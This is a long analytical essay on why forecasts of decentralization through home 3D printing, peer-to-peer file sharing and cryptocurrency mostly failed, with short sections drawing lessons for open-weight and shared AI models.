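Leaving the printer idle raises the cost of each bracket, just as idle generators raised the cost of electricity for Insull's competitors. The figure of 30 cents for wear is right only if the printer runs for all of its 4,000 hours. If the household prints only 20 brackets a year and replaces the printer after five years, the machine costs $4 per bracket, and the total cost of each bracket rises from $4.00 to about $7.70.

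### Materials and attention

The bracket is easy to print because it is a single piece of plastic. A toaster needs heating wire, insulation and a metal case, and most home printers work only in plastics that would soften or melt inside a toaster. According to an early and sympathetic guide to digital fabrication in strategy+business, most printers could handle only one type of material at a time, and the tools best suited runs of 1,000 items or fewer. Many newer models can combine several colours or plastics, but the owner Gershenfeld described would still have to buy the toaster's electrical parts and put them together.

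Designing a part that works is a skill of its own. Make (2013), a magazine for hobbyists, warned that most people who bought a cheap printer on impulse wouldn't know how hard it is to turn an idea into a usable part. It suggested that a few experts might publish designs for millions of others to print. Sites like Bambu Lab's now work this way, which saves owners hours of design work if someone has already designed what they want.

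Better machines have also cut the time people spend on adjustments and failed prints, but people still need a reason to use the printer. Davies notes that people can print spare parts for their furniture and appliances, but asks how often they need to. A household that prints twice a year will have forgotten how the software works each time, and its plastic may have absorbed moisture from the air.

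Professionals can spread the same skills over many customers. CONTEXT finds that "print farms", businesses that run many desktop printers at once, increasingly drive demand for the cheaper models. Hawes observes in *Mid-Scale Manufacturing* that a farm of ordinary desktop printers needs many technicians to run the machines, watch them and remove finished parts. But those technicians deal with the same faults every day, and the printers seldom sit idle.

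### Where printing succeeded

Desktop manufacturing first succeeded with prototypes. Pettis told Dezeen in 2012 that designers who used to wait weeks for a model could now try a new version every hour. Almost by definition, nobody has ordered a prototype in bulk, and the designer already has the file and the skill to change it.

Hearing aids were another early success. Every ear canal is different, so a mould for one customer's shell is useless for the next. A technician scans an impression of the ear, adjusts the shape on a screen and prints many different shells in one batch. Dentistry uses much the same process for crowns, surgical guides and models of teeth. AM Research, a market research firm, estimated dental printing revenue at $5.2 billion in 2024. To make clear braces, Align Technology prints a separate mould for each stage of each patient's treatment, but it centralizes this production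 in a few very large plants.

Printing suits spare parts when the original manufacturer has stopped making them or when the owner is losing money while a machine sits idle. In early 2020, volunteers, universities and small firms printed face shields because factories couldn't deliver enough in time. Once the factories caught up, moulded shields were cheaper.

In all these uses, either hardly anyone else wants the same object or waiting costs more than printing. A home printer also appeals to people whom no factory would supply, such as those making illegal guns. Most of the legitimate work happens in dental laboratories, engineering offices and print farms. Small sellers on sites such as Etsy, whom Lucia counts among Bambu Lab's customers, and hobbyists who print for themselves come closest to the household production Gershenfeld described.

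Printing has even entered mass production. CONTEXT reports that two Chinese makers of industrial metal printers saw very strong demand from the electronics industry in early 2026, mostly for titanium phone parts such as frames and folding-phone hinges. Markillie's caution about the iPhone is partly out of date. But these machines cost over $100,000 each and are used in factories. Anderson's suggestion that people would send their designs to a manufacturer has held up much better than Gershenfeld's idea of a fabricator in the living room.

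### Whether the forecast was only early

The forecasters' best reply is that the machines became good only after everyone had stopped paying attention. Reichental made a version of this argument in 2018, when he told Davies that he was still optimistic, "maybe foolishly". Later evidence supports this argument somewhat. Fabbaloo's *Entry-Level 3D Printer Sales Surge as Industry Revenue Climbs 32%* suggests that $1,000 printers now rival $25,000 ones, and AI tools have begun to help beginners with design. If American purchases kept growing by a third every year, and every printer went to a household that didn't have one, half of American households would have a printer by about 2033.

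That would vindicate Pettis, though 14 years late. The figure is an upper limit, since many printers replace older ones or go to print farms. The comparison with the Macintosh looks less favorable. Fourteen years after the Macintosh launched, about two in five American homes had a computer, a far higher share than have a 3D printer 14 years after *Makers*.

More time is less likely to vindicate the claim that printing will replace factories. Reliable machines reduce the owner's work, but factories can still spread the cost of a mould over 100,000 customers. Half of all households could own a printer and still buy nearly everything they use, much as people with sewing machines buy most of their clothes.

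### What carries over to AI

Training a model, like making a mould, is a large cost that a company recovers from many customers. But a household can't copy a factory's mould, while anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model for almost nothing. Someone who runs such a model at home therefore avoids the cost that made home printers fail, and a model has no equivalent of a printer's limited materials. The owner still has to pay for hardware that may sit idle most of the day, and give the system some attention.

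It is less clear how much work a capable model takes to run at home. The owner has to install it, update it, connect it to files and other programs, and keep attackers from misusing that access. A provider does much of this for millions of customers at once. If home models continue to need as much upkeep as the printers of 2014, enthusiasts and professionals will run them and most other people will use a service. But models might learn to do most of their own upkeep, which no printer could. Running one at home could then be as easy as using a provider's, and the choice would depend on price, quality and what the provider refuses to do.

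## Whether open networks acquire new centres: peer-to-peer systems

Home printers cost money and took skill to use, but a peer-to-peer program was usually free, ran on a computer the user already owned and took a few minutes to install. Tens of millions of people joined peer-to-peer networks around 2000. Attracting users had been the problem for home printing, but for peer-to-peer networks it was harder to stay decentralized once the users had arrived.

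### What each design left central

In the late 1990s people put collections of MP3 music files on ordinary web servers, often at universities. Copyright owners threatened the operators with legal action, and the sites soon disappeared. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, describes much of the later work on file sharing as a search for networks without such an obvious target.

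Napster, launched in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers. The company's servers held only an index of who had which file. A user searched for a name, the index returned the address of a computer that had the song, and the song passed directly from that computer to the user's. But the index belonged to an identifiable company. A US court first ordered Napster to block searches for certain names, such as Metallica, and then to police its whole network for copyrighted material. As the index shrank, users left, and Napster shut the network down in 2001.

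Gnutella, released in 2000, had no index. A computer sent each search to a few neighbours, which passed it on to their neighbours, a method called flooding. Suppose every user searches once every ten minutes, a search takes up 100 bytes, and each one reaches every computer. The load on each computer then grows with the network:

| Users | Searches reaching each computer per second | Incoming data (kilobits per second) |
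|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 30,000 | 50 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,667 | 1,333 |

A telephone modem of the time received at most 56 kilobits per second. With 30,000 users, other people's searches would use most of that capacity, leaving little for the owner's downloads. With a million users, each computer would need about 24 modems to carry them. On Napster, a search took one message to the index and one reply, however many people were connected.

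Gnutella limited the load by dropping each search after a set number of steps. If every computer has four neighbours and a search stops after five steps, it reaches at most 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 484 computers, and the searcher never learns what the rest of the network has. In February 2001 Slashdot's *Running The Numbers* publicized an analysis by a founding developer of Napster, a competitor, who concluded that Gnutella couldn't scale. The arithmetic was sound for the version it covered. Zwillingssterns Weltenwald's *Why Gnutella scales quite well* replies that later versions no longer sent every search to everyone. The network eventually grew past a million computers.

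Some peer-to-peer networks came to give more work to better machines. Kazaa, launched in 2001, and later versions of Gnutella used computers with fast connections as supernodes. Each supernode indexed the files on the ordinary computers attached to it, much as Napster had done for its whole network, and only supernodes passed searches to one another. Gnutella had already become concentrated without anyone planning it. Biddle and colleagues cite measurements showing that a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, mainly because other users downloaded without sharing. Connection speeds also differed widely, and a fast university or office line could carry as much as a thousand modems. Anyone who wanted to disrupt the network could start with those few machines.

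BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, reduced this free riding by splitting files into pieces. People who are still downloading a file upload the pieces they already have, and the program favours those who upload in return. But downloaders relied on a server called a tracker to get each other's addresses, and on websites such as The Pirate Bay to find files.

Distributed hash tables later took over the tracker's job. Each file has an identifier calculated from its contents, and each computer in the table stores the addresses for a small range of identifiers. A lookup moves through computers whose ranges are progressively closer to the right one. If every step halves the remaining distance, finding one entry among a million computers takes about 20 steps, instead of a message to every computer. Van der Sar's (2025) retrospective on two decades of piracy news dates the spread of trackerless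 downloads to between 2005 and 2009.

Distributed hash tables solved the engineering problem that early Gnutella had failed to overcome, but users need a file's identifier to look it up, and people search by name. They also want some assurance that a file with the right name isn't a fake or a virus. So they kept going to websites with search boxes, comments and moderators. Swedish police could still seize The Pirate Bay's servers in 2006, though the site soon returned.

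### What people expected

Salon's *The Gnutella paradox* (2000) appeared in September, a week before a court hearing that might have shut down Napster. It predicted that more than 30 million music fans would look for an alternative if Napster closed, and reported that Gnutella's keenest users thought Gnutella was "harder to sue than Napster". Gene Kan, the program's leading advocate, admitted it had flaws but believed it was ready for widespread use.

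People expected telephone companies, like publishers, to lose control. The founders of Kazaa released Skype, an internet calling program, in 2003. The next year Michael Powell, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said he had known "it was over" when he downloaded Skype.

Biddle and colleagues made a more careful prediction in 2002. They expected severe legal setbacks for any network that let users search the whole world's files. They still suspected that peer-to-peer technology would "remain popular and become more widespread", because home broadband was growing, storage was getting cheaper and the personal computer was becoming a centre of home entertainment. All three trends continued, but they helped video companies far more than they helped peer-to-peer networks.

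### Where the traffic went

BitTorrent carried 35% of all internet traffic in 2004, according to research cited in Slashdot's *BitTorrent Is No Longer the 'King' of Upstream Internet Traffic*. That figure may be unreliable. In 2008, TorrentFreak's *‘Shocking’ 61% of all Upstream Internet Traffic is P2P* said that a couple of dozen traffic reports had all reached different results, and that Sandvine, which published the latest one, sold equipment for slowing peer-to-peer traffic.

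Most of the later figures also come from Sandvine. BetaNews' *BitTorrent usage increases in Europe, drops in US* gives the 2008 and 2013 figures, The Christian Science Monitor's *How streaming video has outpaced file-sharing across the globe* gives the 2015 figure, Fortune (2018) gives the 2018 figure, and TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent is Still the King of Upstream Internet Traffic* gives the 2022 figure. The 2024 figure is from Slashdot.

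| Year | BitTorrent's share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 35% | All traffic |
| 2008 | 31% | All traffic in North America |
| 2013 | 7% | All traffic in North America (18% in Europe) |
| 2015 | 5% | All traffic in North America |
| 2018 | 22% | Uploads worldwide |
| 2022 | Under 3% | Consumer traffic worldwide |
| 2024 | 4% | Uploads on fixed lines |

The upload figures aren't comparable with the others, because BitTorrent users upload far more than most people. BitTorrent's share of traffic can also fall even while its use grows. In 2012 TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Traffic Increases 40% in Half a Year* reported rapid growth in BitTorrent's volume in North America, years after its share had begun to drop. Video from companies' own servers was growing faster.

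By 2024, eight companies accounted for 66% of traffic on fixed lines and 69% on mobile networks, according to Sandvine's *The Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2024). The Nakamoto coefficient is five for fixed lines (Alphabet, Meta, Netflix, Microsoft and TikTok) and three for mobile. In France, the telecoms regulator Arcep (2026) found that Netflix, Akamai, Google, Meta and Amazon delivered 49% of the traffic reaching the main providers' customers at the end of 2025. Their share was 53% at the end of 2023 and 47% at the end of 2024 (Arcep, 2025), so it isn't rising steadily.

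Traffic is a poor measure of control because video takes up so much of it. In figures from AppLogic Networks' *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025), WhatsApp uses about 1% as much data as YouTube per household using each service. But 80% of subscribers on both fixed and mobile networks open WhatsApp, which Meta owns, every day. Skype had fallen to 9% of households and 0.6% of mobile users. Powell was right that telephone companies would lose control of calls, but much of that business went to a few large technology companies.

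### Why the networks lost ground

Indexes have strong network effects, because the site that most people use gets the most new files and the most warnings about fakes. Nottingham describes a related "rendezvous problem", which affects networks of every kind. Two people usually need a third party to help them find each other, even if they then communicate directly.

Slow home connections also held back peer-to-peer networks. In a network without servers, somebody has to upload every byte that somebody else downloads, so members can't on average download faster than they upload. But internet providers had built home lines to download faster than they uploaded. At 256 kilobits per second, a common upload speed in the mid-2000s, sending a two-gigabyte film took over 17 hours.

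That obstacle has shrunk a great deal. Advanced Television's *Faster speeds help upstream usage hit the gas* (2026) compares customers of one broadband system in late 2025. Cable homes could upload at an average of 17.3 megabits per second, enough to send the film in 15 minutes, and fibre homes at 677, enough to send it in 24 seconds. The fibre homes had 39 times the speed but uploaded only 66% more, which suggests that peer-to-peer networks are not recovering there and that slow uploads were not the main reason for their decline. Computer Weekly's *Uplink internet traffic growth breaks further record* (2026) reports that uploads are growing three times as fast as downloads. Sandvine attributes much of the earlier growth to phones backing up photos and videos to cloud services, so a good part of the new capacity carries files to large companies' servers.

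Phones can't easily replace the home computers that once served files all day. Serving files constantly would drain the battery and use up the owner's data allowance, and phone operating systems usually suspend background programs. Sandvine counts about 6.4 billion mobile subscriptions worldwide, compared with 1.4 billion fixed connections. As people moved from computers to phones, they kept downloading files but stopped sharing them.

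Many users also preferred something simpler. The Christian Science Monitor suggested in 2015 that people were paying for streaming partly to avoid the complications and legal risk of file sharing. BitTorrent recovered for a while when films and series became spread over more subscriptions, and TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Traffic is Not Dead, It’s Making a Comeback* reports that Sandvine saw a possible connection. The best evidence that users wanted simplicity is that piracy itself has mostly moved to streaming sites, according to TechSpot's *BitTorrent dethroned as the main source of internet's upstream traffic*. Visitors to these sites only have to press play, although the sites run on central servers and are easier to sue than a dispersed network.

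Lawsuits did the most damage where there was a company to sue. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Grokster, which distributed a file-sharing program, could be liable for its users' copying because it had encouraged them to infringe copyright. Grokster closed that year. Nobody owned the Gnutella protocol, so it was harder to attack in court, as its fans had said. But most people used it through a program from one company, LimeWire, and a court shut down LimeWire's service in 2010. Record companies also sued thousands of individuals, which gave other users another reason not to share files.

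The threat of copyright lawsuits had been a major reason to disperse these networks. Biddle and colleagues point out that a seller with central servers can more easily show advertisements, bill customers and keep accounts. Once record companies and studios were willing to license their work, streaming services could have all the advantages of a central system without its main legal risk.

### Skype and Spotify

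Some companies started with peer-to-peer designs and later chose to abandon them. Skype used its customers' better-connected computers as supernodes, which helped callers find one another. In December 2010 a faulty version of its Windows program crashed many of these machines at once. The remaining supernodes couldn't handle the load, and millions of people lost the service for about a day. Skype's engineers couldn't restart customers' computers, so they added supernodes of their own. In 2012 Microsoft, which had bought Skype, replaced the customers' supernodes with about 10,000 of its own servers. It later sent calls and messages through its data centres too, which made Skype work better on phones and let people receive messages sent while they were offline.

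Spotify's desktop program fetched songs from other listeners' computers as well as from the company's servers. During one week in March 2010, the servers supplied about 9% of the music that people played. Another 36% came from other listeners, and the rest was already stored on the listener's machine. Phones did not use the peer-to-peer system. In 2014 Spotify began to phase it out, saying that it now had enough servers.

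Both companies had controlled the accounts and the software from the beginning, so they had dispersed only the hardware. Using customers' computers saved a young company money on servers and bandwidth. As servers and bandwidth got cheaper and revenue grew, the saving no longer justified the trouble. Users had no say in either change, because a company that writes the only program for its network can move the work back to its own machines with an update.

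### Why open standards don't prevent it

Nobody owns email, and anyone may run a mail server. Nottingham uses email to argue that open standards may be necessary to keep a network dispersed but aren't sufficient. This is Nottingham's own view, not an agreed position of the engineers who set internet standards. Filtering spam has become so complicated that most people and firms leave it to a specialist. Large providers also decide which mail looks suspicious. If one of them rejects messages from a small server, the server's owner can no longer reach a large share of the people they write to and can do little about it.

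The chat standard XMPP failed in a different way. It lets customers of one service talk to customers of another, as email does, but only if both operators agree. Many of the largest operators refused, so their users could talk only to people on the same service. Open systems also change slowly, because many independent parties have to adopt each new feature, while a company can release it on its own.

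Nottingham still thinks standards can help, because they can make it easier for people to switch providers and governments can require companies to use them. The European Union has begun to require this of large messaging services under its Digital Markets Act, and Arcep wants it to strengthen those rules. If that works, it will be because a regulator can identify the companies and compel them to connect their services.

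### Files that nobody can recall

Biddle and colleagues' forecast about files has held up much better than the forecasts about networks. They assumed that some buyers of any widely sold song, film or program will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them, and that people have fast connections to one another. If so, a lock on a file can only delay copying, because one person who breaks it can give everyone else an unlocked copy. This had already happened with DVDs, where code for removing the protection spread over websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made developing it a crime. Other locks had typically lasted months or years, but few people had wanted what they protected.

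In their account, copying needs a source of new files, a way to carry them, devices that can play them, storage and a means of search. They thought the law could disable only search, and only where it relied on an index of everyone's files. Without such an index, friends and students would keep exchanging files in small groups, and anyone who belonged to two groups could carry files between them. This works well for popular songs but badly for obscure ones, so a file that nobody can withdraw from circulation may still be hard to find.

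"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) advised publishers to compete with piracy on convenience and price instead of strengthening copy protection. Apple removed copy protection from the songs in its store in 2009, and streaming services later made listening easier than copying. The music industry won back many customers this way without regaining control of the files.

The forecast that nobody could stop the copying turned out to be right, but the forecast that nobody would control the network was mostly wrong. Around 2000 it was easy to treat the two as one. A network that provides a continuing service has to find files, carry traffic, repair faults and keep its users every day, so a larger or better-run competitor has repeated chances to take those users. Copying is harder to stop because once a file gets out, a single surviving copy is enough to make more.

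Model weights can be copied and shared like an MP3. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which one of the fibre homes described above could download in a little over three hours. But almost any home computer could play an MP3, while far fewer machines can run a model of that size at a useful speed, because it needs expensive hardware. Regulators could therefore restrict access to the hardware, an option record companies lacked, at least until the hardware gets cheaper or smaller models become as capable. Biddle and colleagues left industrial secrets out of their argument because companies don't distribute those to thousands of strangers. The weights of an unreleased model are such a secret until somebody publishes or steals them.

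An AI service that its provider constantly updates is more like the network. Subscribers rely on the provider's servers, its newest model and its security fixes, and a copy of last year's weights includes none of these. A regulator that finds such a service is doing harm can order the provider to change the model for all users at once, but once the weights are public, an order to the developer affects only the next model.

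## Whether a protocol can prevent concentration: cryptocurrency

Skype and Spotify belonged to companies, and file-sharing networks paid their users nothing for uploading. Bitcoin avoided both problems because no company owned it and it paid the people who kept it running. If rules written into software can keep a network decentralized, Bitcoin should be the best example.

Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that started cryptocurrency, proposed electronic cash that people could send to each other without a financial institution. Normally a bank stops people from spending the same digital money twice. Nakamoto gave that job to a public ledger that many computers keep together. Anyone could join or leave without permission, and if two versions of the ledger conflicted, the one with more computation behind it would win. The computers "vote with their CPU power", according to the paper's conclusion,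 reprinted in HackerNoon's *Bitcoin White Paper*. Tying votes to processors guarded against Sybil attacks, in which one person invents many identities to get more votes, because anyone who wanted more votes had to pay for more processors. Every home computer had a CPU, so in 2008 this sounded close to one vote per computer.

### How mining works

1. People broadcast their payments, and each miner gathers some of the waiting ones into a block.
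2. The miner adds a fingerprint of the previous block, which links the blocks into a chain, and a payment of new coins to itself.
3. The miner runs the block through a formula that produces an unpredictable number. If the number is below a target, the block is valid. If not, the miner changes a few digits in the block and tries again. Nobody knows a faster method than guessing.
4. The first miner to succeed broadcasts the block. Everyone else can check it almost instantly, and the miners start on the next one.
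5. About every two weeks the software adjusts the target, so that the network keeps finding a block roughly every ten minutes however many machines have joined.

To undo an old payment, an attacker has to redo the work for that block and every later one while the other miners keep extending the real chain. An attacker with more than half of the mining power will eventually succeed, and one with less might succeed by luck. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, the pseudonymous developer b10c (2025) estimates that a pool with 40% of the power has about a 50% chance of outpacing everyone else for six blocks.

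### Why miners pool

Each guess has the same chance of success, so a miner with a millionth of the total power finds a millionth of the blocks. At one block every ten minutes, the average wait is ten million minutes, or 19 years.

| Share of all mining power | Average wait for a block | Chance of finding none in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 19 years | 95% |
| One ten-thousandth | 69 days | 0.5% |
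| 1% | 17 hours | Practically zero |
| 25% | 40 minutes | Practically zero |

A block currently earns 3.125 new bitcoins plus a small amount in fees. The smallest miner in the table therefore earns about 0.16 bitcoin a year on average, or roughly $10,000 if a bitcoin costs $60,000. But if the equipment lasts five years, the miner has a 77% chance of never earning anything, while still having to pay for electricity every month.

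A pool gives miners a steady income in place of this lottery. Its operator sends each member a block to work on, with the reward already addressed to the pool. Members send back near misses, called shares, which meet an easier target and show how much guessing they have done. They can't keep a winning block for themselves, because changing the address would change the number that the formula produces. According to *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025), most major pools pay a fixed sum for each share. The operator bears the risk of an unlucky month and charges a higher fee for it.

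Large pools need a smaller reserve for their size to cover this risk. A pool with 1% of the mining power expects to find 43 blocks in 30 days, and its results typically vary by about 15%. A pool with 25% expects 1,080, and its results vary by about 3%. Still, a hundred pools with 1% each could all pay their members steadily. This variation therefore explains why small miners need to join a pool, but it does little to explain why a few pools became so big.

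Very few Bitcoin blocks go to miners who work alone. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) reports 41 up to 28 November, which is less than one block in a thousand.

### Who owns the machines

Pools spread the income but don't make the hardware cheaper. Early miners used ordinary computers and then graphics cards, until manufacturers made chips that only run Bitcoin's formula. Large companies buy these chips in bulk and sign long contracts for power where it is cheapest. By 2025, b10c considered home mining negligible next to industrial mining.

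A small difference in cost is enough to produce this result. The total reward is fixed, so each machine a miner adds lowers what every machine earns, including the miner's own. Suppose a machine earns $1 a day and the miner already has a share *s* of the network. Adding one more machine brings in $1 but reduces the earnings of the miner's other machines by *s* dollars in total. Expanding is worthwhile as long as 1 − *s* is more than the daily cost of a machine, so a miner whose machines cost 80 cents a day stops at 20% of the network. Five such miners would make up the whole network, and anyone whose machines cost $1 a day would earn no profit.

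This model is simple, with every miner able to expand freely at a constant cost. But it suggests that a 20% cost advantage can drive out every household and still leave several large miners. Rosenthal expected a slightly different outcome, in which a single participant might take over.

The best measurements of who owns the machines are several years old. In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2022, first published in 2021), Makarov and Schoar traced payments from the 20 largest pools to individual miners. The top 10% of miners controlled 90% of the mining capacity, and about 50 miners had close to half. From 2015 to early 2020, between 60% and 80% of the capacity was in China. Concentration rose when the price of bitcoin fell and when the reward for a block halved, which happens about every four years, presumably because miners with high costs shut down first.

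If that pattern still holds, the past year has probably favoured large miners. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that by late July, mining difficulty, which tracks the computing power in use, had fallen 19.9% from its November 2025 peak.

### The largest pools

| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% |
| 2019–2022 | About 35% | About 75% |
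| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% |
| May 2026 | 47% | 84% |
| October 2026 | 48% | 85% |

The first three rows come from b10c. The last two come from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* and each cover about a week of blocks. In October, Foundry had 26.6%, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%. Pool mining was less concentrated than at the end of 2023 but much more concentrated than in 2017. The Nakamoto coefficient was three, down from the five that Srinivasan and Lee counted in July 2017.

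The true number may be two. Several smaller pools have sent their members blocks almost identical to AntPool's, which led b10c and others to suspect that these pools relay AntPool's work under their own names. Nobody outside the pools knows what agreements they have. If the pools that b10c listed in 2025 were still relaying AntPool's work in October 2026, AntPool's group had about 32%, and together with Foundry it had 58%.

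### Ethereum

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Its block producers, called validators, now deposit at least 32 ether each, and the software picks one at random to propose each block. Validators who break certain rules lose part of their deposit. Specialized chips and power contracts therefore no longer give block producers an advantage. But 32 ether costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a validator's computer has to stay online, so many people use a staking service instead of running their own validator.

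In October 2024 the staking service Lido had 31.7% of the deposited ether and the exchange Coinbase had about 14%, according to figures that Rosenthal cites. Lido passes its deposits to dozens of companies that run the computers, so it has less direct control than its share suggests, though it decides which companies take part. Validators with a third of the deposits can stop the network from finalizing new blocks, and Lido's share was just short of that.

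Ethereum has more diverse software than Bitcoin because several teams write independent programs for it. A validator runs one program to agree on the chain and another to process transactions. Rosenthal found that the two most popular programs of each kind had nearly 70% of the market for agreeing on the chain and 82% for processing transactions. The main danger is that a bug in one program could affect a large part of the network at once.

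The clearest case of concentration moving from one layer to another is how Ethereum assembles its blocks. Traders can profit from the order of transactions, for example by buying just before somebody else's large purchase. Finding these opportunities takes expertise, which would have given big validators an advantage, so Ethereum's developers encouraged validators to leave the work to specialists. Traders send bundles of transactions to "builders", who assemble whole blocks and bid to have them included. The validator whose turn it is signs the block with the highest bid, so a small validator can earn as much from a block as a large one.

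In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* that three builders together had about 90% between October 2024 and August 2025. In a sample of about 7,000 blocks, roughly a day's worth, Rated's *PBS Landscape* gives Titan 50.6%, BuilderNet 29.9% and Quasar 15.5%. Because Titan alone had a majority, the Nakamoto coefficient for builders in that sample was one.

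Zhang and colleagues attribute the concentration to the auction itself. A bid that is 0.001 ether too low earns nothing, so traders with valuable bundles prefer a builder that usually wins, and their bundles then help it win again. They identified 75 streams of transactions that went mainly to particular builders and provided 71% of the builders' revenue from trading. They conclude that the design made concentration inevitable, which is a strong claim given that their evidence covers three years of one market. The auction did help small validators, as its designers intended. A validator can also build a block without any of these companies if it is willing to give up some income.

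### The services people use

Most people who own cryptocurrency neither mine nor validate. Makarov and Schoar excluded the roughly 90% of Bitcoin's transaction volume that had no economic meaning, such as people moving coins between their own addresses, and found that exchanges and similar businesses were involved in 75% of the rest from 2015 onwards. At the end of 2020, intermediaries held 5.5 million bitcoins for their customers, about a third of those in circulation.

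Exchange-traded funds have since let people invest in bitcoin without holding any. Investors own shares in the fund, and a custodian holds the keys to the coins. When eleven such funds began trading in the United States in January 2024, Coinbase was the custodian for eight of them.

Many people also use stablecoins, which are designed to stay worth one dollar. In 2024 Rosenthal put the combined value of the two largest at $134 billion. DAI, the largest billed as decentralized, was worth $5 billion. Rosenthal takes this as a sign that users don't care about decentralization. A reader objected that big traders hold much of the supply, so the totals don't show what ordinary users prefer. Either way, Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze their coins at any address, so governments can order them to do it.

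Even people who keep their own keys usually reach the ledger through a company. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike built two applications on Ethereum and reported in *My first impressions of web3* (2022) that almost every such application relied on one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, to read the ledger. A phone can't store the whole ledger, so the application gets the data from a company's server. The server's responses were unsigned, and the applications accepted them without checking.

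Marlinspike also made a digital artwork with an ownership record on the ledger. The marketplace OpenSea removed it without explanation. The ledger still listed Marlinspike as the owner, but the artwork disappeared from Marlinspike's own wallet too, because the wallet relied on OpenSea for what to show.

Marlinspike's explanation is that "people don't want to run their own servers, and never will". Staltz, in *Some people want to run their own servers*, disputes this as a generalization but agrees that a surprising amount of centralization is happening. The claim is too strong if it means everyone, but it is enough for concentration that most people feel this way, just as most people never wanted to look after a 3D printer.

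### What the defenders get right

Bitcoin's defenders reply that pool members can leave, that anyone can check the ledger, and that nobody has been able to rewrite it at will.

Members do leave mining pools. In June 2014 the pool GHash.io briefly passed half of Bitcoin's mining power, and its share fell after a public outcry. Binance's pool lost about 65% of its power between December 2025 and October 2026 and closed in November. Its members could point their machines at another pool without switching them off, but the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) noted that many might go to Foundry, AntPool or F2Pool. Leaving limits what a pool's operator can do but does not necessarily reduce concentration. Makarov and Schoar add that the value of leaving depends on who the members are. If a few large miners supply most of a pool's power, the decision to leave is mostly theirs, and they could agree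 to stay.

Censorship is a good test of this reply, because a pool's operator normally decides which payments go into a block. Suppose every pool refused to process somebody's payment except OCEAN, which lets its members choose the payments themselves. OCEAN had 2.9% of all mining power in October 2026, so it would still include the payment after about six hours on average. To block the payment, the other pools would also have to reject OCEAN's blocks, which takes more than half of all mining power. So a small independent pool protects users well until a majority colludes. Two or three operators are enough for a majority, so that protection depends a lot on their members being ready to leave.

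The ledger itself is better protected, because anyone with an ordinary computer and enough storage can check every block. That computer will reject a block that creates too many coins or spends someone else's, however much computing power the miner has. Miners with a majority of the computing power could reverse recent payments or keep new ones out, but everyone would see it, and their coins and machines would probably lose much of their value. Attackers have reversed payments on smaller networks where a majority was cheap to rent, including Ethereum Classic in 2020, but nobody has done this to Bitcoin.

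Ethereum's ledger has been rewritten by agreement once, in 2016, after a thief took tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether. Ethereum's developers released software that moved the money back, and most users adopted it. Those who refused kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. So a small group of developers could propose a rewrite but couldn't force anyone to accept it.

The reply is weak for exchanges and custodians. When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its customers could inspect the blockchain, but that didn't get their money back. Customers can leave an exchange before it fails, but most people who want to buy or sell will then need another one. The protocol has succeeded in keeping anyone from altering the record at will, but it hasn't stopped a few companies from controlling how most people use the record.

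### Paying people to run a shared model

A network that paid people to train or run a shared AI model, as Long proposes, would also reward computing power, so large contributors would have some of the advantages they have in mining. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) study how much it costs to keep the influence of *s* participants for *T* periods. If influence comes from something that people can divide, reuse and move between identities, such as hardware or money, the cost grows more slowly than *s* × *T*. For example, someone can keep the influence of 100 participants for 1,000 periods by buying 100 machines once. The owner still pays for electricity in every period, which Maleki and colleagues treat separately. They prove that changing the protocol's rules can't remove this advantage as long as influence depends on the same resource. Whether somebody gains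 a dominant share also depends on economies of scale.

The large operators are already moving into AI. ChinaTechNews reports that Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf, all Bitcoin miners, have signed multi-billion-dollar deals for AI data centres, and that Hut 8's contracts total $26.6 billion. These companies have power supplies and experience running huge numbers of machines, and they move to whatever pays best. If a shared model paid better than their current customers, they would probably join, and most households would be competing with them.

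A network for training AI might avoid one cause of concentration in mining. Bitcoin miners join pools to get a steady income because they win rewards by chance, but a training network could pay small contributors for each piece of work. Bitcoin's two best defences would be harder to reproduce. Anyone can check a new block almost instantly, while Long's network still lacks a reliable way to check its members' training work. Contributors who leave Long's network also can't take the model with them, whereas miners who leave a pool still have the same ledger.

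The network could separate pay from control by paying operators for computing power and giving each person one vote on what the model may do. It would then have to make sure that each voter is a real person and hasn't sold their vote. Even so, a few operators that supplied most of the chips could threaten to take them elsewhere.

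## Whether the failed forecasts are a fair sample

How much we can learn about a fifth forecast from four failed ones depends on how the four were chosen. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for fair samples. If an event has happened *r* times in *m* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Home power, desktop manufacturing, peer-to-peer networks and cryptocurrency give no successes in four trials, so if they were a fair sample, the next forecast of decentralization would have a 1/6 chance of coming true.

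According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), the rule assumes that the trials are independent and that, before the first one, every long-run success rate from zero to 100% seems equally likely. Even under these assumptions, four failures are weak evidence for a general law. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that all *N* trials in a series will fail is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). After four failures, the chance that the next six forecasts will also all fail is therefore only 5/11, or about 45%.

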